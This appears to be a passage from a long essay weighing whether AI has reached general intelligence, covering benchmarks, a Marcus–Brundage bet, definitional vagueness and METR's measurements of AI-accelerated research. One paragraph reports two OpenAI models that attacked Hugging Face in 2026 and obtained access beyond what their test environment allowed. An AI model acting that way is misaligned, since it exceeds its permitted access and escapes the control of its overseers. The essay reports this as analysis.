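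Brockman was selling the model and Huang was selling the chips, so their word adds little to the public record of what Astra can do, though they could still be right.

### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research association, examined that record a week after the launch. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It also noted that no test is generally accepted.

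Software alone can't pass some of these tests. The Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the others. The society's entries for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, cite evidence from earlier GPT models.

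Astra's results on tests of practical work were uneven, and it often failed. AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell from these figures whether Astra outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter.

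The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. Crediting Astra with the discovery would treat the achievements of two systems as those of one. The distinction matters under a definition that requires breadth in one system, as Burnell and colleagues' does, but perhaps not under OpenAI's charter.

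### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus has done more than most critics to say in advance what would change his mind. On 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, and both men accepted that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to charity, and if it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000. The bet is therefore worth taking for Brundage only if the chance of success is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters give him only a 17% chance of winning.

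None of the ten tasks is physical. The rules allow some tailoring of a system to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The first four tasks are meant for ordinary adults, the next two for experts and the last four for the most capable people alive.

| Task | State of the evidence in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | No known success | Marcus |
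| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | No known success | Marcus |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | No known success | Marcus |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Met for small turn-based games | AGI Society |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No known success | Marcus |
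| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No known success | Marcus |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No known success | Marcus |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No known success | Marcus |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguably met by an unreleased OpenAI model | AGI Society |
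| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Done for a very hard proof, but not yet for the required sample | AGI Society |

Marcus wrote on the day of Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He has a stake in the bet, and a lack of known successes is weak evidence because it covers both tasks that AI has failed and tasks that nobody has properly tested. The judges are supposed to decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, even if no one has attempted it.

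The evidence now goes against him on three tasks, at least in part. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is close to what task 4 requires, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The two men later narrowed task 10 to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert, and Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that this is within reach. The proof itself is a candidate for task 9, if the judges count mathematics as science and accept that the model had little help. The amount of help is disputed. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

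If the judges allow all three, Brundage needs five more. If prize-winning books and screenplays stay out of reach, those five have to be the film, the novel, the obituaries, the legal briefs and the code. Each requires reliability, whether that means answering dependably, making nothing up or leaving no bugs.

Marcus and Chen and colleagues disagree here. A lawyer who invented a case would be in serious trouble, but nobody would conclude that the lawyer lacked general intelligence, and Chen and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to a machine. The bet also sets a standard that people don't meet, since a typical adult could do perhaps four of the ten tasks. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality, as both men agreed, but failure would be only weak evidence against it.

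### AGI without a singularity

The argument in *Nature* is fairly strong on its own terms. If general intelligence means the kind individual people have, and doesn't require reliability or a body, the best models of 2026 have a good claim to it. By that definition, AGI had arrived by February 2026, or by 2023 if generality alone is enough, but no runaway improvement has followed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop is still too weak in 2026 to produce it.

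Better machines have followed quickly, as Vinge expected, but the explosion has not. The threshold view can explain this well, because the trigger in the two-stage model is a machine that can replace AI researchers, which is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary person across many subjects. Chalmers also allowed decades for each step, so a few years without an explosion don't refute him.

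If the singularity is the point at which machine intelligence equals human intelligence, as it is commonly defined, and Chen and colleagues are right, then it has already happened and most people's daily lives continued as before. Few of those who use the word would accept that. *Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to the *Nature* comment, suggests that "AGI has arrived" still sounds so dramatic because people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. The term therefore brings the singularity to mind even when an author has carefully distinguished AGI from superintelligence. Someone can accept that machines have matched the intelligence of individual people and still expect the singularity in 2030, in 2045 or never.

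## The case that there is no single line to cross

The dispute over whether machines have matched human intelligence continues partly because nobody has settled what "matched" means. A fourth group thinks nobody can, because no single line separates machine from human intelligence. They conclude that machines haven't crossed such a line and aren't about to. People reach this view by different routes, and some of their arguments prove less than others.

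### Two systems and three skills

Suppose that a machine and a person take three tests, each with a maximum of 100 points. These scores are invented.

| Skill | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 |
| Writing | 60 | 60 |
| Planning a project | 30 | 70 |

To say which of them is more intelligent overall, someone has to decide how much each skill counts. If all three count equally, both average 60, and the machine is exactly at human level. If mathematics counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the machine wins by 67.5 to 57.5. If planning counts for half instead, the person wins by 62.5 to 52.5. With weights $w_m$ for mathematics and $w_p$ for planning, and all three weights adding up to 1, the machine's lead is

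$$40\,(w_m - w_p)$$

The machine is ahead if mathematics matters more than planning, and no further testing of the machine can tell us whether it does.

Even when people agree on the weights, the result depends on how they combine the scores. One could argue that a severe weakness in one skill spoils the use of the others, and so multiply the scores instead of adding them. The cube root of the product is then 54.5 for the machine and 59.4 for the person. All three skills still count equally, but the tie has become a clear win for the person.

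If the machine's planning improves by five points a year while everything else stays the same, it catches up with the person after four years on the weights that favour planning. It would have been ahead on the weights that favour mathematics even if it couldn't plan at all. After eight years, it is at least as good as the person at all three skills, so no choice of weights can put the person ahead.

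The weight given to each ability matters less when we compare people with each other, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI is more uneven, far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that because of this unevenness, AI could meet different definitions of AGI years apart. If it had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all of them at about the same time.

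I think this argument succeeds against parity. It is much weaker against Good's ultraintelligent machine, which outperforms people however the tasks are weighted. Some tasks, though, have a limit on how well any intelligence can do them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives the example of forecasting the exact weather a year ahead, which chaos makes practically impossible. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this and that people are already near the limit on them.

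### Whose interests the idea serves

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make the political argument that the term refers to no particular technology and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That is a strange test of intelligence, because the same system could pass or fail depending on what its competitors charge.

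Hanna and Bender think the vagueness of AGI is useful in two ways. It makes a program that predicts words look capable of fixing homelessness or the climate. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The vagueness also provides an excuse for taking public money and avoiding regulation while everyone waits for AGI. Hanna and Bender connect it with the Stargate infrastructure project and with a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had just passed.

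This explains why a company might like the word, but it isn't evidence of what the machines can do. Drug companies, for example, profit from the word "cure", and some of their drugs do cure people.

A related criticism is that talk of a singularity makes one future look inevitable. Fisher and Severini trace this habit to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 turned the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than he was about how. Kurzweil called it our "destiny". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, avoids that kind of language, but Fisher and Severini think he still treats technology as a single force with its own fate.

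They worry that the belief that AGI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. A company that is certain somebody will build AGI has a strong reason to build it first, and so do its rivals. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains that the promise of imminent AGI skews other debates about AI.

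Extrapolating curves is risky, though sceptics do it too. In the early 2000s Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. The historical argument, however, is about whether people have to keep developing AI, and there could be a single line to cross even if they don't.

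### Would anything follow?

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think that even if people agreed on a definition of AGI and a machine met it, very little would happen next. They are known for calling AI a "normal technology". The term is less dismissive than it sounds, because their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), counts electricity and the internet as normal.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion would leave no doubt about success, and because the weapon had immediate effects on the war and then on world politics. The paper predicts that AGI will have neither a clear moment of success nor such immediate effects.

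They argue that the effects will be slow because a technology has to spread through the economy before it changes much. Companies have to design products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to write rules. This took decades with electricity and computing. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted.

Slow adoption also makes AGI hard to recognise. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we allow it to run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can settle the question. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to check, and those based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that are good at benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that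 people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

There is some evidence of slow adoption. According to figures from Altman quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used its reasoning models on a given day in 2025. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan gave a reason why employers might be right to hesitate. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. These measurements predate the models released in the autumn. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, in which case an employer can give it just those. But if it fails at any task three times in ten, its chance of completing a task five times in a row is $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

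An AI company, however, can use its own system for research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt it. The journalist Derek Thompson draws a contrast with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He writes that if the case for superintelligence is right, the first country to pass the self-improvement threshold might gain a lasting advantage.

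Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They wrote in 2025 that self-improvement might cause some abrupt effects and that people should watch for it, but that definitions of AGI don't capture it. In 2026 Narayanan defended the "normal technology" view only "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards such a discontinuity. They object to AGI as a milestone but accept that there could be a different one.

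I am less convinced by their distinction between capability and power. They say capability belongs to the system, while power depends on the surroundings that people design for it, so no level of capability by itself ends human control. The two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a limited counterexample. OpenAI never lost control of them completely, but their capability got them access that nobody had designed their test environment to give them.

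### "No mechanistic path"

One can also argue that today's AI can't reach any such line. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, saw "no mechanistic path" from current AI to the recursive improvement that a singularity needs. Erden does believe in a singularity, and thinks AI redesigned on principles from evolutionary biology could bring one fairly soon. Evidence from 2026 bears on several parts of the claim about what current systems lack.

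**Learning without forgetting.** Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors on the training data. If those data cover only a new task, the network can lose much of what it learned before. Developers can mix in old examples, but the store of examples keeps growing. This limitation still largely holds for a single model. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games by keeping a record of its reasoning, which Erden would not count as learning because it leaves the network unchanged. But the limitation may not matter much for recursive self-improvement, because a model that designs its successor doesn't have to retain what it found if the successor's training includes it.

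Erden argued that neural networks are too opaque to combine well with older, more precise methods such as search and planning. Developers have partly worked around this by letting models write and run ordinary programs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, a task that requires many steps in the right order. The agent needed human help once, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials.

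**New knowledge.** No model can learn from data that don't exist, and Erden saw this as a barrier to expanding knowledge. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof can't have been in Claude's training data, because nobody had found one before. Missing data is therefore no longer a barrier to new knowledge, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check every step.

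AI research itself is a harder case. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

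The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats and carried on with it. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

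Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since. Still, this is the most direct evidence here on whether AI can replace AI researchers. It partly supports Erden, because the agents planned badly over several days. They also had poor judgement about what makes a result worth publishing, but that isn't among the defects that Erden stressed.

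Erden also remarked that people rarely mentioned a singularity as a real prospect for current AI. By May 2026, Jack Clark was writing in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so Hanna and Bender's warning about interests applies to him.

### Bald men, heaps and the Bay Area

A word can lack a sharp boundary and still be useful. The standard example is an ancient puzzle:

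1. A man with no hair on his head is bald.
2. If a man with $n$ hairs is bald, so is a man with $n + 1$.

If adding one hair to a bald man's head always leaves him bald, then adding 100,000 hairs one at a time leaves him bald with a full head of hair. The same reasoning makes a single grain of sand a heap, if one starts with a heap and removes one grain at a time. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning, but hardly any of them conclude that there are no bald men.

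One popular solution is to consider every reasonable way of making the word exact. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indefinite. In the example with three skills, each set of weights is a way of making "as intelligent as the person" exact. At the start, the machine passes under some weights and fails under others, so the claim is indefinite. After eight years it passes under all of them, so the claim is definitely true. This shows how "human-level" can have clear cases without one correct set of weights, although some difficulty remains because people also disagree about which skills to test.

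Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away, and a driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz counts as part of it, but its edges become disputed on arrival. Toner similarly compares AGI to a cloud that looks compact from a distance, and thinks AI is now inside it. If they are right, disagreement over definitions has grown because AI has got closer to AGI.

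Narayanan compares AGI to Hawaii, a group of islands that explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as their ship approaches. The islands stand for recursive self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence, and he thinks that none of these implies any other. He agrees that AGI is already here in the economic sense, since today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving.

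The two comparisons lead to different expectations. Someone who keeps driving into the Bay Area will soon be inside it on any map, but someone who lands on one Hawaiian island still has to cross the sea to reach the next. The better comparison depends on how tightly abilities are linked, which Chalmers left open. Narayanan doubts that the link is strong and points to medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years no matter how clever the drug's designer is.

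Toner advises naming a particular milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Neither requires a theory of intelligence. For example, a company could test whether AI had replaced its researchers by sending them all on leave and seeing whether progress slowed. Narrow terms can be ambiguous too. Narayanan points out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean a program that tries small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which has existed for years, or a system that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. But a forecaster can specify in advance which meaning they intend.

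## Evidence on whether AI progress jumps or climbs steadily

AI test results appear to show many jumps. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months. But the way people calculate a score can make it jump even when the underlying ability rises steadily. A similar jump in the ability itself would be evidence against the view that the singularity is a gradual change.

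### How scoring creates jumps

If the 100-step job that one mistake could ruin had only ten steps, a model with accuracy $q$ per step would complete it with probability $q^{10}$.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 19 percentage points on single steps and by 79 on whole tasks. At lower accuracies, scoring whole tasks hides progress. A model that improves from 50% to 60% per step goes from 0.1% to 0.6% on the whole task, which most people would read as no progress.

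A score that can't fall below 0% or rise above 100% has to flatten out at both ends, so steady progress looks fastest in the middle. Converting a score $p$ to log-odds removes the floor and the ceiling:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. In log-odds, that is a rise from −2.94 to 3.71, or about 0.475 a month if the rise was steady. At that rate, the score would reach 26% after four months and 79% after nine, so more than half of the total gain in percentage points would come in those five months, even though the log-odds rose steadily throughout.

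This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI revised the test partway through. The real scores didn't follow the line. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in the spring of 2026, when a steady climb would have reached roughly 70%, so scores rose faster than the line after that. Progress could have accelerated, or the corrected problems could explain part of the faster rise.

There is no special reason to prefer log-odds as a scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but no measure of AI has such equal steps. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This makes it equally hard to justify calling a new model a huge leap or calling the whole curve smooth.

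### Emergent abilities

All-or-nothing scoring was at the centre of a dispute in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. If important abilities can appear like this, the next model might have one that nobody has prepared for.

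Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols in each answer, the sharp rise became smooth. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model ranked the right option first. The researchers also made image-recognition networks seem to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

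Wei and colleagues had already accepted in 2022 that exact matching might hide gradual gains, but they thought this explained only some cases. Later work partly supports them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their overall error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the tasks were scored gradually. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that some jumps are predictable. They briefly trained small models on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing.

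So the scoring rule explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. Even a jump it explains is real for anyone who needs all ten steps done.

### What continuity allows

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as computing and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test safeguards on one generation of AI and correct them before the next. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, the plan would very likely miss some major problem.

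This assumption concerns general capabilities, so a single ability such as arithmetic could still appear suddenly. It also does not limit how fast capabilities improve in calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, the inputs could grow explosively and capabilities could grow continuously with them. One can therefore accept approximate continuity and still hold the threshold view.

Past technologies give a rough idea of how common jumps are. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends. She found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than the earlier trend would have in a century, including the first nuclear weapons and the discovery of superconductors that work at much higher temperatures. Her group had picked some of the trends because people suspected a jump, so a random set of 37 trends would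 probably contain fewer.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy released per dollar.

### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, avoids percentages by measuring difficulty in human working time. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experts to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

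$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $P(t)$ is the AI's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $\beta$ is 1, the AI's chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as $h$.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

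The first five figures in the table come from Understanding AI, a technology newsletter. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
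| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR's first measurements, published in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Faisal, the latest doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. The trend has steepened, but it still looks more like a climb than a series of jumps.

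METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons at any one time differ greatly. If one field's horizon is 100 times as long as another's and both double every 3.6 months, the second field reaches any given horizon two years after the first. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, the delay would be almost four years. Faster progress therefore brings the dates in the sliding view closer together but does not make them the same.

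### How far to trust the horizon

METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing the estimates would take a lot of skilled work, since timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that they estimated would take people much longer than the old ones.

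The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so the doubling time stays the same. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which would change the doubling time.

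However, equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls mostly within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the models probably improved less than the tenfold increase suggests.

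### The step up to reasoning models

There is better evidence of a real jump around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves to earlier results on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three of the four measures, the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

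This jump happened because, over a few months, developers began to let models work longer on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Progress then settled into a faster but steady rate rather than continuing to accelerate.

Epoch also tested a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The two lines predicted better overall, but several accelerating curves did almost as well on particular measures, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, but the comparison included only models released up to March of that year.

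Three of Epoch's four measures of AI progress accelerated, and those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration.

METR found a similar gap in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

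### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

None of these measurements shows why progress has sped up. Whether AI itself is the cause matters for the threshold view. To find out, METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, and it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

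Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

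METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version. Outsiders can therefore check the rise in benchmark scores to some extent, but have to trust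 METR about its cause.

METR received no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Even the published part is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

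A single jump could also look like a faster trend. Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its earlier Opus models, scored much higher when they appeared in 2026. Before METR's study, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but says that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Epoch found the same pattern for reasoning models.

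### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress is harder than it sounds. AI improves through more computing for training and through better software. Call their growth rates $g_c$ and $g_s$, so that overall progress is $g_c + g_s$. If $g_c$ stays the same, doubling the total requires software to improve at

$$2(g_c + g_s) - g_c = 2g_s + g_c$$

That is $2 + g_c/g_s$ times the old rate. If the two sources used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software used to contribute twice as much as the other source, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

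Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If progress in software is proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$, where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing for experiments, speeding it up two to three times with the same $C$ takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would need to increase perhaps tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, although such reports can be too optimistic.

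A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with AI agents' poor results on open-ended research. The simplest explanation is that AI has greatly sped up people's work without replacing their judgement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

Others doubt that benchmark progress carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A constant gap would shift the dates without changing the trend,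 but if the slower growth continues, it is a serious objection to using METR's trend as a guide to the automation of research. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speed-up plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.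 But the factor of two is a convention, and the process of AI development need not change when the speed-up reaches it.

### What each view expects next

If the pace of AI progress doubled once and stayed there, the trend line would be steeper but there would be no explosion. The threshold view predicts that the pace will keep rising as AI takes over more of the research, from twice the old rate to three times and then five, without matching growth in computing or staff. In METR's measurements, the time horizon would then double at shorter and shorter intervals. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

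An AI has an infinite horizon as soon as its chance of success stays above 50% however long the task is. This is another way a measure can become infinite while the ability behind it stays finite.

If the singularity is a gradual change, occasional jumps like the one to reasoning models should continue, with fairly steady progress between them. AI's effect on research should grow slowly or level off, because the need for experiments, data and human decisions limits it. Machines should become useful for designing tests or choosing research questions years after they master work that can be checked.

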